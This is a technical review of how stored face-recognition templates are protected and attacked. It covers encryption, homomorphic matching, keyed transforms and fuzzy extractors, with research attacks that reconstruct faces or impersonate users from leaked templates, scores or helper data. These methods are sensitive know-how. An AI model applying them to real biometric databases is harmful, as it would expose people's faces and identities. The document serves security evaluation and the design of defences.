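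The court's other argument is much stronger. It said that even if reversal were possible, a signature exists for only a tiny fraction of a second and Facebook never stores it. This protects people like Zellmer from database theft whether or not the extractor is secret, but it doesn't protect enrolled users, whose templates have to be stored.

Technology & Marketing Law Blog criticises the ruling for confusing data that by itself identifies a person with data that someone can use to identify a person. Companies routinely combine datasets, and Facebook could have combined a signature with the caption on the photograph.

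The ruling reflects the evidence in one case, and a later plaintiff could submit inversion experiments. Perkins Coie points out that the court did not say whether data counts as unable to identify someone when identification is possible but would take significant engineering effort. The adapter attack on public extractors suggests that the effort may be small.

A more recent appeal, in the Seventh Circuit, also involved face templates, which Samsung's Gallery app makes from photographs saved on a user's phone or tablet. As Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026) explains, the court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Samsung because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the company controlled the data. The court therefore didn't have to decide whether anyone could turn the templates back into faces.

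## Defences that keep a key secret instead of a design

A vendor that can't keep its extractor secret for years can protect the templates with a key instead. A key is a random number that the system needs to read or match the templates, and its strength is easy to calculate. Guessing a 128-bit key takes 2^127 attempts on average, so a billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need about five trillion years.

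Nobody can quantify the protection from hiding an extractor the way they can for a key. The extractor has millions of secret weights, but an attacker rarely has to guess them, because a public model that behaves similarly is often good enough. A nearly correct key is useless to an attacker, because a single wrong bit makes the template decrypt to noise.

Keys are also easier to change than designs. An operator can decrypt a database with the old key and encrypt it with a new one without the enrolled people or their photographs. Bhatta and colleagues propose using a retrained extractor as a key, but replacing it requires either the people or their photographs. Each customer or enrolled person can also have a different key.

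The figure of five trillion years applies only if the attacker has to guess the key, not if they find it stored next to the data. It is also irrelevant if something else is easier to guess, as in the scheme for 3D faces that Zhou assessed.

### The requirements of ISO/IEC 24745

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the standard numbered 24745, sets requirements for protected templates because people cannot replace a face as they would a password. It defines the requirements as follows:

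- **Irreversibility:** knowing the protected template doesn't help anyone determine any information about the original biometric data.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can link two protected templates to each other or to the person they came from.
- **Renewability:** an operator can make many unlinkable protected templates from the same person's face, and each still works for recognition.

Irreversibility is a strict requirement that a template would fail even if it revealed only the person's sex. Gomez-Barrero says that nobody has yet proposed a general way to measure it, because the usual cryptographic calculations assume uniformly random data, and neighbouring values in a biometric template are correlated. Designers therefore tend to test their schemes against whichever attacks they can think of.

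Unlinkability is easier to measure, on a scale from 0 (unlinkable) to 1 (fully linkable). In an example from Gomez-Barrero, a scheme scored 0.02 with properly chosen keys and 0.45 with poorly chosen ones. ISO/IEC 24745 does not cover key management, so vendors need another source of advice on generating and storing keys.

### Why systems can't hash a face like a password

An ordinary cryptographic hash would avoid the problem of storing a key, since it has none. But templates of the same person always differ slightly, and hash functions are designed to amplify small differences, as Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021) note in *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems*.

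Rounding the template before hashing it isn't enough. Suppose a system kept only the sign of each of the 512 numbers, and each sign had a 99% chance of being the same in a new photograph. A plain hash would match only if all 512 signs agreed. If the signs varied independently, that would happen in about 0.6% of genuine attempts (0.99^512). Fuzzy extractors correct such errors before deriving a secret.

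### Encryption at rest

The simplest use of a key is to encrypt the stored templates with a standard cipher such as AES. This protects the templates on a stolen disk or backup as long as the thief doesn't also have the key. Encryption takes very little computation, because an ArcFace template is only 2 kilobytes, and it doesn't affect recognition accuracy.

The system has to decrypt a template to compare it. An intruder on the running machine can read the template from memory at that moment, or obtain the key, as a local administrator can on Windows Hello. ISO/IEC 24745 therefore does not count data decrypted before comparison as a "pseudonymous identifier", its term for the part of a protected template that represents the person.

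### Secure hardware

A vendor can reduce this exposure by keeping the key, the templates and the matching inside a chip that the rest of the device cannot read. Apple does this for Face ID with the Secure Enclave.

ISO/IEC describe eleven arrangements for storing and comparing biometric data, several of which use a token, such as a smart card. The template never has to leave a token that both stores it and does the comparison, but a token that only stores the template must send a copy to a reader or server at every check. A passport chip is also a token, but it stores a photograph of the face, so a thief who reads it gets the face without having to invert a template.

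Secure hardware suits a phone or a personal access card, where the system only has to check one person's claimed identity. It is much less suited to finding an unknown person among a million, because a small chip has little memory and computing power. People also have to carry the device and replace it if they lose it. But a thief has to attack one device at a time instead of stealing a central database.

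The chip still reveals whether a face matched. A smart card probably can't run a modern extractor, so the card reader has to compute the new template and send it to the card. Someone who controls the card reader could then send arbitrary templates. Rahimi and colleagues use that kind of access to recover a template from about 10,000 yes-or-no answers. The card can prevent this by locking permanently after a fixed total number of failures.

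### Matching templates while they stay encrypted

With homomorphic encryption, a server can calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result, which only the holder of the secret key can read. Suppose Anna's template is (3, 4) and Ben's is (4, 3). The server stores E(3, 4), which contains the first number of each template, and E(4, 3), which contains the second. When a visitor with the template (3, 4) arrives, the server calculates

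3 · E(3, 4) + 4 · E(4, 3) = E(25, 24)

without learning any of the encrypted numbers. The key holder decrypts the result and divides by 25, the product of the two templates' lengths. The visitor's similarity is 1 to Anna and 0.96 to Ben.

Homomorphic encryption used to be too slow for large databases. *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) made it much faster. It replaces the largest numbers in each template with 1 or −1 and the rest with 0, so the server only adds and subtracts. It also packs several templates into each encrypted number, as the scores 25 and 24 fit side by side in 25,024, so one addition updates several scores.

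The team timed a search through a million templates on an eight-core desktop processor. They also reimplemented earlier systems, including HERS, which multiplies as in the example above, and MFBR-ID, which looks up precomputed results.

| System | Time per search | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.063 s | 2 GB |
| HERS | 48.9 s | 16.5 GB |
| MFBR-ID | 0.545 s | 132.1 GB |
| IDFace, slowest setting | 0.753 s | 6.6 GB |
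| IDFace, fastest setting | 0.126 s | 4.1 GB |

The fastest setting takes only twice as long as an unprotected search and loses little accuracy. On IJB-C, the share of genuine comparisons accepted at a false match rate of 0.1% fell from 98.39% to 97.78%. In searches with false alarms for 1% of people who weren't enrolled, the share of people correctly identified fell from 96.42% to 95.19%.

IDFace achieves this speed partly by leaving the visitor's template unencrypted. An intruder on the matching server can therefore collect the template of everyone who uses the system, but can't read the database. The secret key is on a separate server, which could be tamper-proof hardware and has access to every similarity score.

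Anyone who sees the comparison scores may be able to recover templates from them, a risk that designers have often underestimated. Bassit, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision*, consider a service provider that holds the key while another company stores the encrypted templates. The provider enrols artificial faces whose templates it knows. The system then compares every later visitor with those faces too, and the provider calculates the visitor's template from the scores. Between 50 and 192 scores were enough to recover templates that always passed, even at strict false match rates.

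The provider carries out the attack without breaking the encryption or departing from the protocol. The attack requires an extractor similar to the system's to compute the artificial templates, so concealing the architecture might hinder an outsider who obtained the scores, but not a provider that runs the extractor itself.

The remedy is to compare the scores with the threshold while they are still encrypted. *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at LG Electronics. The system also encrypts the visitor's template, so the server has to multiply two encrypted numbers as well as add them. This requires fully homomorphic encryption, as *CipherFace* (2025) notes for encrypted distance calculations in general. The server also can't directly check whether an encrypted score exceeds the threshold,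 so it evaluates a polynomial that is close to 1 for scores above the threshold and close to 0 for those below.

On a 24-core server processor, a search through 44,228 real face templates took 7.13 seconds. The encrypted system reached a different decision from the unencrypted one in only one of 2,211,400 comparisons, a false match that occurred because the polynomial is inexact near the threshold. With eight graphics cards, the encrypted system searched 524,288 artificial templates in 0.22 seconds, not counting network transfer or the client's own encryption and decryption. IDFace searches twice as many templates in about half the time on a desktop processor, so hiding the visitor's template and the scores still takes a lot of computation.

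The system also needs a lot of memory. HyDia, the earlier system it builds on, needed more than 33 gigabytes on the server. De Micheli and colleagues reduced this to 11 gigabytes or less for databases of up to a million templates, and cut memory use on the client's device by about 14 gigabytes.

The LG design gives the secret key to the client, the device that submits the visitor's face. The client can't normally see the database, but if it colluded with the server, the two could decrypt every template. An operator with many terminals would have to give them all the same key or store a separate copy of the database for each. A dishonest client could also craft queries to learn about individual numbers in the stored templates. De Micheli and colleagues suggest splitting the key so that several parties have to cooperate to decrypt anything, but they have not built this.

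### Keyed transforms

In a keyed transform, the system uses a key to scramble each template and compares the scrambled versions, so it does not have to store or decrypt the originals. If a scrambled template leaks, the operator gives the person a new key and enrols them again.

Otroshi Shahreza, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2022), in *MLP-Hash*, propose a transform with these steps:

1. Use the person's key as the seed for a random number generator, and fill the weights of a small neural network with its output.
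2. Adjust the weights so that the rows of each layer's matrix are at right angles to one another and have length 1.
3. Run the template through the network, setting negative numbers to zero after each layer.
4. Replace each output with 1 if it is above the average output, and with 0 otherwise.

The network needs no training. When the person returns, the system repeats the steps with the same key and counts how many bits differ. If the outputs at enrolment are (0.9, 0.1, 0.4, 0.0), their average is 0.35 and the stored bits are 1010. A new photograph might give (0.8, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1), which has the same average but produces the bits 1000. An ordinary hash would give completely different results for the two sets of outputs, but here only one bit differs, and the system can accept a certain number of differences.

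The table shows how many genuine comparisons the system accepted on LFW at a false match rate of 0.1%. In the last column, impostors submit their own faces along with the victim's stolen key.

| Extractor | Unprotected | Key secret | Key stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.73% | 98.86% | 95.54% |
| FaceNet | 93.17% | 90.90% | 59.42% |
| Inception-ResNet | 93.33% | 99.42% | 47.40% |

Accuracy can rise when the key is secret because the key acts as a second password. Impostors use different keys, so their bits are unrelated to the victim's even if the two people look alike. Once the key is stolen, the system can tell people apart only by their faces, and the transform has discarded some of the detail. ArcFace's templates still work well in this case, but those from the other two extractors do not.

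The last column assumes that the operator has set a stricter threshold to account for stolen keys. With the original threshold, the system would accept genuine users as often as before, but it would also accept more than 0.1% of impostors who had the victim's key.

Templates of the same person made with different keys are almost impossible to link. For ArcFace templates from MOBIO, the linkability score fell from 1.0 to 0.01. But the transform takes about 62 milliseconds, and to identify an unknown person, the system has to repeat it with each enrolled person's key. At that speed, searching a million people would take 17 hours on one processor, so individual keys are practical only for checking a claimed identity.

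Giving each person a different key has an important advantage over concealing the extractor. A concealed extractor computes everyone's template with the same function, so a few hundred image-template pairs can be enough to invert all its templates. With individual keys, pairs from other people don't reveal how a victim's template was scrambled. A single key shared by everyone lacks this advantage, because the transform is then effectively another hidden layer of the extractor, and an attacker who can submit images and read the protected templates can still collect pairs.

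### Inverting protected templates with a stolen key

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Breaking Template Protection*, attacked MLP-Hash, homomorphic encryption and BioHashing, an older keyed transform, under the full-disclosure model of ISO/IEC 30136, which assumes the attacker has stolen the key. For MLP-Hash and BioHashing, they ran photographs through the extractor, scrambled the resulting templates with the stolen key, and trained an inverter to turn the scrambled templates back into faces. For homomorphic encryption, the attacker decrypts the templates before inverting them.

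The table gives the attack success rates on LFW at a false match rate of 0.1%. An attack succeeded if an unprotected system with the same extractor accepted the reconstructed face. The ArcFace attack is white-box, while the others are black-box and use ArcFace in the training loss.

| Extractor | BioHashing | MLP-Hash | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 92.69% | 77.51% | 95.92% |
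| ElasticFace | 92.79% | 77.10% | 93.91% |
| Swin | 85.21% | 63.62% | 87.52% |
| HRNet | 68.29% | 30.83% | 73.51% |
| RepVGG | 56.30% | 24.49% | 60.58% |

Once the key is stolen, homomorphic encryption offers no protection, because decryption restores nearly the whole template, and BioHashing offers little. MLP-Hash reduces the attack's success rate, particularly with the less accurate extractors, but the attack on ArcFace still succeeds more than three times out of four.

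Hiding the extractor made almost no difference to the attack on homomorphically encrypted templates. The results were very similar whether the training loss used the attacked extractor itself (white-box) or substituted ArcFace or ElasticFace (black-box). On one extractor, AttentionNet, the black-box attack with ArcFace did better than the white-box attack.

These results also show that a designer's own security test can be misleading. The 2022 paper had already tested MLP-Hash with a stolen key, using a numerical solver to look for a template that would produce the same bits. On MOBIO, with ArcFace and a false match rate of 0.1%, the solver succeeded in 9.05% of attempts. The trained inverter succeeded in 78.57% against the same transform.

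The same caution applies to FaceCloak, which Banerjee, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe as needing no secret key. It trains a separate small network for each enrolled template. The system makes 50 variations of the template by adding noise or blanking out some of its numbers. It also makes 50 contrasting templates from artificial faces and unrelated directions. The network learns to give the variations similar strings of 64 bits and the contrasting templates different ones. The system then discards these examples and stores the network with the enrolled person's 64 bits.

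With ArcFace on LFW, the defence barely reduced the share of genuine comparisons accepted, from 96.2% to 95.7%. Training takes about 1.5 seconds on a graphics card, and checking a face takes 0.28 milliseconds. Each person's network takes up 0.57 megabytes, so a million people would need 570 gigabytes, compared with 2 gigabytes for ordinary templates.

In a preliminary test on 500 protected templates, an attacker who had the networks recovered none of the originals. The attack started from ten guesses per template and adjusted each guess to bring its bits closer to the stored ones. This method is much like the solver whose results understated the risk to MLP-Hash, and the paper reports no test with a trained inverter. A system has to store the networks where it can use them, so a thief might well get them along with the bits.

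### Splitting a template between servers

An operator could also store different parts of each template on different servers, so that breaking into one server doesn't expose a whole template. In *Face Reconstruction from Partially Leaked Facial Embeddings*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested how much of a template an attacker needs. They removed randomly chosen numbers from each template and trained an inverter on the rest. The attacker knew the extractor's weights and which positions had leaked. The table gives the success rates for ArcFace at a false match rate of 0.1%, averaged over five random selections.

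| Share of template leaked | MOBIO | LFW | AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40.00% | 51.58% | 12.26% |
| 20% | 91.81% | 87.32% | 47.76% |
| 50% | 99.90% | 96.13% | 80.89% |
| 90% | 100% | 96.57% | 84.77% |

Splitting each template between two servers gives almost no protection, since the attack works nearly as well on half a template as on 90% of one. With five servers, a thief who breaks into one gets about 102 of the 512 numbers, enough for the attack to succeed on 87% of LFW templates. With ten servers, it still succeeds on about half of them.

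The attack works with so few numbers because templates are highly redundant, and each part contains some information about the whole face. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work without the extractor's weights, but knowing the weights made little difference in many of the attacks on complete templates.

A safer method splits each number instead of the list. To store the number 7, for example, the system picks a random number from 0 to 99, such as 63, and stores it on one server. It stores 44 on the other, because 63 + 44 = 107, which leaves 7 after dropping the hundreds. Either stored number on its own could belong to any original number from 0 to 99, so a thief who steals from only one server learns nothing about the original number, even with the extractor's weights and unlimited image-template pairs.

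The random shares work like a key of the same length as the template, so a thief who obtains both parts can recover the template. The servers also have to cooperate at every match. They can reassemble the template, which exposes it briefly, or run a joint calculation that keeps the shares apart but takes more time and communication.

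## Defences that must hold when everything stored has leaked

An intruder who copies everything on a server, or steals a phone, may get the secret key along with the templates. Fuzzy extractors are meant to remove the need for a stored secret, so that a system could keep a hash of each face, as password systems do for passwords.

### How a fuzzy extractor works

At enrolment, a fuzzy extractor takes a finished template and produces a random-looking key and some helper data. Despite its name, it is not part of the neural network that computes templates. Later, anyone with a similar enough template can combine it with the helper data to get exactly the same key. According to *Fuzzy Extractors*, the paper that introduced the idea, the helper data need not stay secret, because the key looks random even to someone who has that data.

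Many designs use a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, to tolerate differences between photographs of the same person. Suppose templates have three numbers and the lattice consists of all points whose coordinates are multiples of 10. Someone enrols with the template (3, −2, 14), and the nearest lattice point is (0, 0, 10). Subtracting the template from the lattice point gives an offset of (−3, 2, −4). The system stores this offset as helper data, along with a hash of the template, and deletes the template.

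A new photograph of the same person gives (4, −1, 12). To check it, the system takes these steps:

1. Add the offset, which gives (1, 1, 8).
2. Move to the nearest lattice point, (0, 0, 10).
3. Subtract the offset, which gives (3, −2, 14), the original template.
4. Hash the result and compare it with the stored hash.

A stranger with the template (−4, 6, 2) ends up at (−7, 8, 4), which has a different hash.

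The hash matters because the original definition of a fuzzy extractor protects only the key, and assumes that nobody stores it in the open. In *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) give an example that meets the definition but still exposes the template. The template is equally likely to be 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 or 13, and the key is that number divided by 4 and rounded down. The key is perfectly random, but anyone who finds a stored key of 2 knows that the template was 8 or 9. A login system has to store something to compare new attempts with, so Prabhakar and colleagues consider only designs that store a one-way hash.

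### How helper data leaks the template

In the example with three numbers, a thief can ignore the hash and reverse the signs of the offset. The result, (3, −2, 4), has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the real template. This works because two of the three numbers are small compared with the spacing of the lattice. For each of those two, the nearest lattice value is 0, so the offset is the number itself with its sign reversed.

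The same thing happens in Facial-FE, a 2021 scheme that splits each template into blocks and moves each block to the nearest point of a lattice, either the 8-dimensional E8 lattice or the 24-dimensional Leech lattice. With E8, Prabhakar and colleagues found that most coordinates of the nearest lattice points are zero, so the offset contains much of the template. With the Leech lattice, most coordinates equal the same constant, which the attacker can subtract.

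The offset also lets an attacker narrow down whose face it is. The attacker runs several photographs of each candidate through the login procedure with the stolen offset. Photographs of the right person keep producing the same result, as they must for login to work, while other people's often scatter across neighbouring lattice points. Eliminating candidates whose results scattered reduced the attacker's uncertainty from 3.62 bits to 0.024 with E8, and from 4.98 bits to 0.06 with the Leech lattice. The starting figures are low because the collection has only about 10,000 people, so only the size of the drop is informative.

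Choosing a random lattice point at each enrolment, as the classic version of the method does, would not fix this. In the example, the system might pick (170, −60, 420) and store an offset of (167, −58, 406). The attacker can subtract the lattice point nearest to that offset, (170, −60, 410), and still get (−3, 2, −4). The calculation isn't always exact with real lattices, but it recovers enough to be useful to the attacker.

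Also choosing the lattice at random hides a single enrolment much better. In Prabhakar and colleagues' version, the helper data mixes the 180 numbers of a shortened template with 60 secret random numbers. An attacker can combine the equations to cancel out the secret numbers, but this leaves only 120 equations for 180 unknowns, too few to solve for the template. A second enrolment brings the total to 240. Two enrolments of the same photograph were enough to recover the template exactly for all 1,000 images tested. Enrolments from different photographs, which would add noise, were not tested.

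*IronMask Modular Architecture for Protecting Deep Face Template* (2021) describes IronMask, a face scheme that stores a hashed codeword and a matrix that turns the template into that codeword. The paper claims at least 115 bits of security against the attacks known at the time. *Hypersphere Secure Sketch Revisited* (2024) presents an attack on IronMask that recovers the original template in practical time from several enrolments of one face, even when the templates differ by some noise. This is a serious weakness because the scheme is meant to let people enrol again after a theft, or with several organisations at once.

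The general problem was also known before Facial-FE failed. *FEHash*, an earlier paper on protecting face templates, reports that Simoens and colleagues had already shown how to link and reverse protected templates using leaked offsets.

### The PIPE attack

Prabhakar and colleagues turned these leaks into pictures with an attack called PIPE. The attacker knows the protection scheme and can query the protected model, but doesn't know the weights of the neural network behind it. The attack has four steps:

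1. Submit public face photographs to the protected model and collect the helper data for each.
2. Clean up the helper data, for example by removing the random lattice point.
3. Train a diffusion model, a type of image generator that gradually refines random noise into a picture, to produce each photograph from its cleaned-up helper data.
4. Feed in the stolen helper data.

The team protected FaceNet templates with three versions of Facial-FE. They trained PIPE on photographs of 9,177 celebrities from the CelebA collection and tested it on 1,000 other people from each of three collections. The table shows how often unprotected FaceNet matched the reconstruction to the enrolled photograph, at a false match rate between 0.6% and 1.5%. The last column covers DSCasConv, the older inverter that failed on ElasticFace's templates.

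| Protection | PIPE, CelebA | PIPE, CASIA-WebFace | PIPE, LFW | DSCasConv, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Facial-FE, E8 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 81.8% |
| Facial-FE, Leech | 65.1% | 61.6% | 65.1% | 19.3% |
| Facial-FE, Leech with random points | 66.5% | 61.4% | 63.7% | 0.8% |

PIPE succeeded about as often with the random points as without them, presumably because it removes them before training. Anyone who tested the last version against DSCasConv alone would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

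Facial-FE's designers claimed it was secure at a setting that rejects 70% of genuine attempts. Prabhakar and colleagues instead tuned the scheme for accuracy, so that it accepted 80% to 96% of them. PIPE therefore breaks the version that an operator might want to use. A finer lattice would tolerate only smaller differences and probably leak less, but few operators would accept a system that rejects most genuine attempts.

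### Snapper-FE

The same paper proposes a scheme without an offset, called Snapper-FE. At enrolment, it works as follows:

1. Convert the template of 512 numbers into 504 whole numbers, and split these into 21 blocks of 24.
2. Snap each block to the nearest point of the Leech lattice.
3. Pick a random number for each block and hash it together with the lattice point, which gives 32 bits.
4. Store the 21 hashes and the 21 random numbers, and delete everything else.

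At login, the system repeats the first two steps, hashes the new lattice points with the stored random numbers, and accepts the face if at least 4 of the 21 hashes match.

If each number in the three-number example is treated as a block, the system would store separate hashes of 0, 0 and 10. A new photograph gives (6, −1, 12), which snaps to (10, 0, 10), so the first hash no longer matches. Facial-FE would have used the offset to correct that difference, but Snapper-FE can't, so it has to accept faces that match on only a few blocks.

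PIPE failed against Snapper-FE even when it was trained on Snapper-FE's hashes. FaceNet accepted 0.4% to 1.1% of the reconstructions. The protected system accepted 3.6% to 4.0%, about the same rate at which it accepted strangers' photographs.

Removing the offset makes the system less accurate. Each cell in the table gives the share of genuine attempts accepted, followed by the false match rate.

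| Collection | No protection | Facial-FE, Leech | Snapper-FE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 91.1% / 0.6% | 92.3% / 3.3% | 83.5% / 4.0% |
| CASIA-WebFace | 76.9% / 1.5% | 80.3% / 3.7% | 67.1% / 4.9% |
| LFW | 94.5% / 1.2% | 94.8% / 4.5% | 89.4% / 5.4% |

A system can recover some accuracy by taking several pictures at login and using the majority result. In a test on 1,000 people, using 25 pictures instead of one raised the share of genuine attempts accepted from 85.1% to 93.4% and lowered the false match rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Checking a template takes about 0.9 milliseconds, so the extra pictures add little time.

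### Impersonation without a reconstruction

A thief who only wants to log in doesn't need the victim's picture. At a false match rate of 4%, 25 random faces yield one false match on average. Someone without the stolen data would have to try those faces on the live system, which could lock the account after a few failures. A thief who has the hashes and can run the neural network can test the faces privately, then submit one that works. With majority voting, the thief would need faces from about 77 people, which are still easy to find in any public collection.

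Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that the low threshold of 4 blocks increases the risk of impersonation, and leave addressing it to future work. They also cite tests from 2023 and 2026 in which a printed photograph unlocked many smartphones, so the thief may not need a sophisticated method to fool the camera.

A stricter threshold would help only up to a point. Any scheme that relies on stored data alone lets a thief test guesses offline, so it can't be stronger than its false match rate allows. Even if Snapper-FE could reach a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a thief with enough precomputed templates would need only about 90 seconds to find a match. Zhou's estimate for 3D faces, that 89 attempts would defeat a 71-bit secret, reflects the same limit.

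### What the proof covers

Snapper-FE comes with a proof that limits how often an attacker can recover a template close to the original from the stored data. The limit is the sum of three terms, which correspond to three ways for the attacker to succeed:

- **Guessing blindly:** the attacker picks a likely template without using the stolen data. No scheme can prevent this.
- **Guessing one block:** the attacker guesses a block's lattice point, hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. This term is Q × 2^−h, where Q is the number of guesses and h measures how unpredictable the most predictable block is, in bits.
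- **Repeated random numbers:** two blocks happen to get the same random number, so that equal hashes reveal equal blocks. This is very unlikely if the random numbers are long enough.

The proof therefore guarantees strong protection only if h is large, and Prabhakar and colleagues have not measured h for real faces. But their own false match rate limits how large it can be. If 4% of strangers match on at least 4 blocks, two strangers match on at least 0.16 blocks on average (0.04 × 4). With 21 blocks, strangers must match on at least one of them in at least 0.76% of comparisons (about 1 in 131). That block's most common lattice point must occur in at least that fraction of faces, so h is at most about 7 bits. After 131 guesses, the second term reaches 1, and the proof no longer guarantees any protection.

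This suggests a better attack than PIPE, though it doesn't show that Snapper-FE is broken. PIPE's failure was predictable because a neural network has almost no chance of learning to reverse a hash. An attacker could instead run a large collection of faces through the face recognition network, hash every block with the victim's stored random numbers, and note which hashes match the victim's. Each match reveals one lattice point, which gives the approximate values of 24 numbers in the template. Different strangers would match on different blocks, and the attacker could combine these matches.

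The attacker might not need all 21 blocks. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel inverted ArcFace templates using only a fifth of the numbers in each, and still succeeded on 87% of LFW templates. They had the exact numbers, whereas lattice points are approximate, so the success rate here could be much lower. The published experiments don't test inversion from only some of the blocks, which would be more informative than testing another image generator.

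Such guessing takes little computation because each block's hash is stored separately. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest hashing several blocks together, which would force an attacker to guess them all at once but would also make genuine users fail more often. They also suggest combining the face with another biometric. Irises seem much better suited to this approach than faces. *Fuzzy Extractors are Practical*, by Chase and Shukla, reports an iris system with 105 bits of entropy that accepts 92% of genuine attempts.

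Concealing the neural network would hinder both kinds of guessing, because the attacker has to turn each face into a template before hashing it. But a device that recognises faces by itself also stores the network, so a thief who takes everything stored there gets the network too. An operator could run the network on a separate server, but would then have to keep it out of the thief's reach, as with a key.

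### Features trained to resist inversion

Other researchers have tried to train the recognition system to produce templates that are hard to turn back into a face. These defences use no key or hash, and their designers support them with experiments. The results therefore depend heavily on whether the attacker in those experiments could train a new inverter on the protected templates, as a real attacker with query access would.

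*Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction* (Mi, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proposes MinusFace, which disguises a photograph before a phone sends it to a recognition server. A neural network redraws the face as accurately as it can, and the phone subtracts the redrawn version from the original, using an expanded version of the image with 192 layers. The difference is almost blank when converted back into a picture, but the layers still contain details that identify the person. The phone shuffles the layers into a random order, converts them back into a picture and sends that. The server's recognition model, trained on such pictures, is 99.78% accurate on LFW, compared with 99.77% for an unprotected model.

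Mi and colleagues let the attacker retrain against their defence, MinusFace. The attacker disguised photographs from a collection of 1.3 million and trained a network to recover the originals. Two earlier defences had faced attackers trained on at most 100,000 images in their original tests, and both largely failed against the larger training set. The pictures recovered from MinusFace stayed very blurred.

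However, the test measured how closely the recovered pictures resembled the originals, not whether anyone could recognise the person. *DecoyFace* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) checked the identities. On LFW, 87.02% of the pictures recovered from MinusFace contained a detectable face, and 83.61% of those faces matched the right person best. That is about 73% of all the recovered pictures, so a blurred picture can evidently still identify someone.

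MinusFace also doesn't protect the template, which the server computes from the disguised picture. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) attacks the templates of MinusFace and three similar systems. The attacker queries the system with public photographs and trains a small network to translate the system's templates into the format of a public face generator. This is much like the adapter attack described earlier, but with a non-linear translator.

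The table shows how often, on average, four public recognition models accepted the reconstructions at a false match rate of 1%. The test used 1,000 people from CelebA-HQ. MAP2V is an attack that searches for a matching face without any training, and IRSE50 is an unprotected extractor.

| System | Generator without translation | MAP2V | Trained translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 7.5% | 77.9% | 83.7% |
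| DCTDP | 5.6% | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| PartialFace | 5.5% | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| HFCF | 7.1% | 28.0% | 83.1% |
| MinusFace | 5.3% | 20.2% | 67.6% |

HFCF seems to prevent most reconstructions by MAP2V, but the retrained translator succeeded almost as often against HFCF as against the unprotected extractor. MinusFace still gave some protection, although the translator succeeded against it more than three times as often as MAP2V. The most lenient of the four models accepted 96.5% of the faces reconstructed from MinusFace templates, and the strictest accepted 44.5%.

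Han and colleagues also retrained their translator on HFCF templates protected by a further transform. The success rate, as judged by ArcFace, fell from 76.9% to 15.4% with either PolyProtect or SlerpFace, but only to 71.6% with MLP-Hash. The MLP-Hash test used the same key for everyone, so it did not measure the protection provided by the individual secret keys that the scheme is meant to use. The 15.4% results are encouraging, but they come from one translator design, and a better one might succeed against these transforms, as PIPE did against Facial-FE.

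### Sending a decoy

DecoyFace (Ren and colleagues, July 2026) is designed to give an attacker a convincing picture of the wrong person, so that the attacker has no reason to suspect that the system protects its data. It is meant for systems in which the phone runs the first layers of the recognition network and sends the intermediate results to a server.

The phone separates those results into the part that matters most for reconstructing a picture and the rest. It replaces the first part with a decoy person's. It then divides the rest into 16 groups, keeps 3 from the real user and fills the other 13 from a bank of 5,000 other faces. Finally, it multiplies everything by a random power of two. The server removes the decoy's part and recognises the user from what remains, with 99.77% accuracy on LFW.

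In the paper's tests on LFW, an attacker who intercepted the data recovered a plausible face more than 99% of the time, but it was the right person in only 2.93% of those cases with one type of inverter and 0.74% with another. It is unclear whether this attacker retrained on protected data. The attacker trains on pairs obtained by querying the phone's part of the network, but the paper doesn't state outright that the phone applied the decoy to them. If it didn't, the inverters were trained on unprotected data and tested on protected data, which would make the low figures much less impressive.

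FaceObfuscator, an earlier defence in the same comparison, shows how much this can matter. The outside attacker recovered no detectable faces. A dishonest server that processed the data and then trained on it recovered faces in 89.45% of cases on LFW, and 88.33% of those were the right person. Training may not explain the whole difference, because the server had also processed the data.

DecoyFace did much better in the server test, where the attacker certainly retrained on processed data. The recovered face was the right person in at most 0.34% of cases across five collections. But the server recognises people from the same data, so the data must still contain their identities. An inverter that used a face recognition model to judge its output, as most of the attacks on ordinary templates do, might extract more.

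The protection is also very sensitive to how many of the user's groups are kept. On CPLFW, a face dataset with varied poses, keeping 4 groups instead of 3 raised the share of correctly identified faces from 2.63% to 83.48%, while recognition accuracy barely changed. A defence that fails so abruptly may have little margin against an inverter slightly better than those tested.

Ren and colleagues don't test the final template that DecoyFace's server computes for matching. An attacker who steals those templates and can query the whole system could train a translator on them, as Han and colleagues did with MinusFace. The decoy would probably make little difference, because the server is trained to ignore it.
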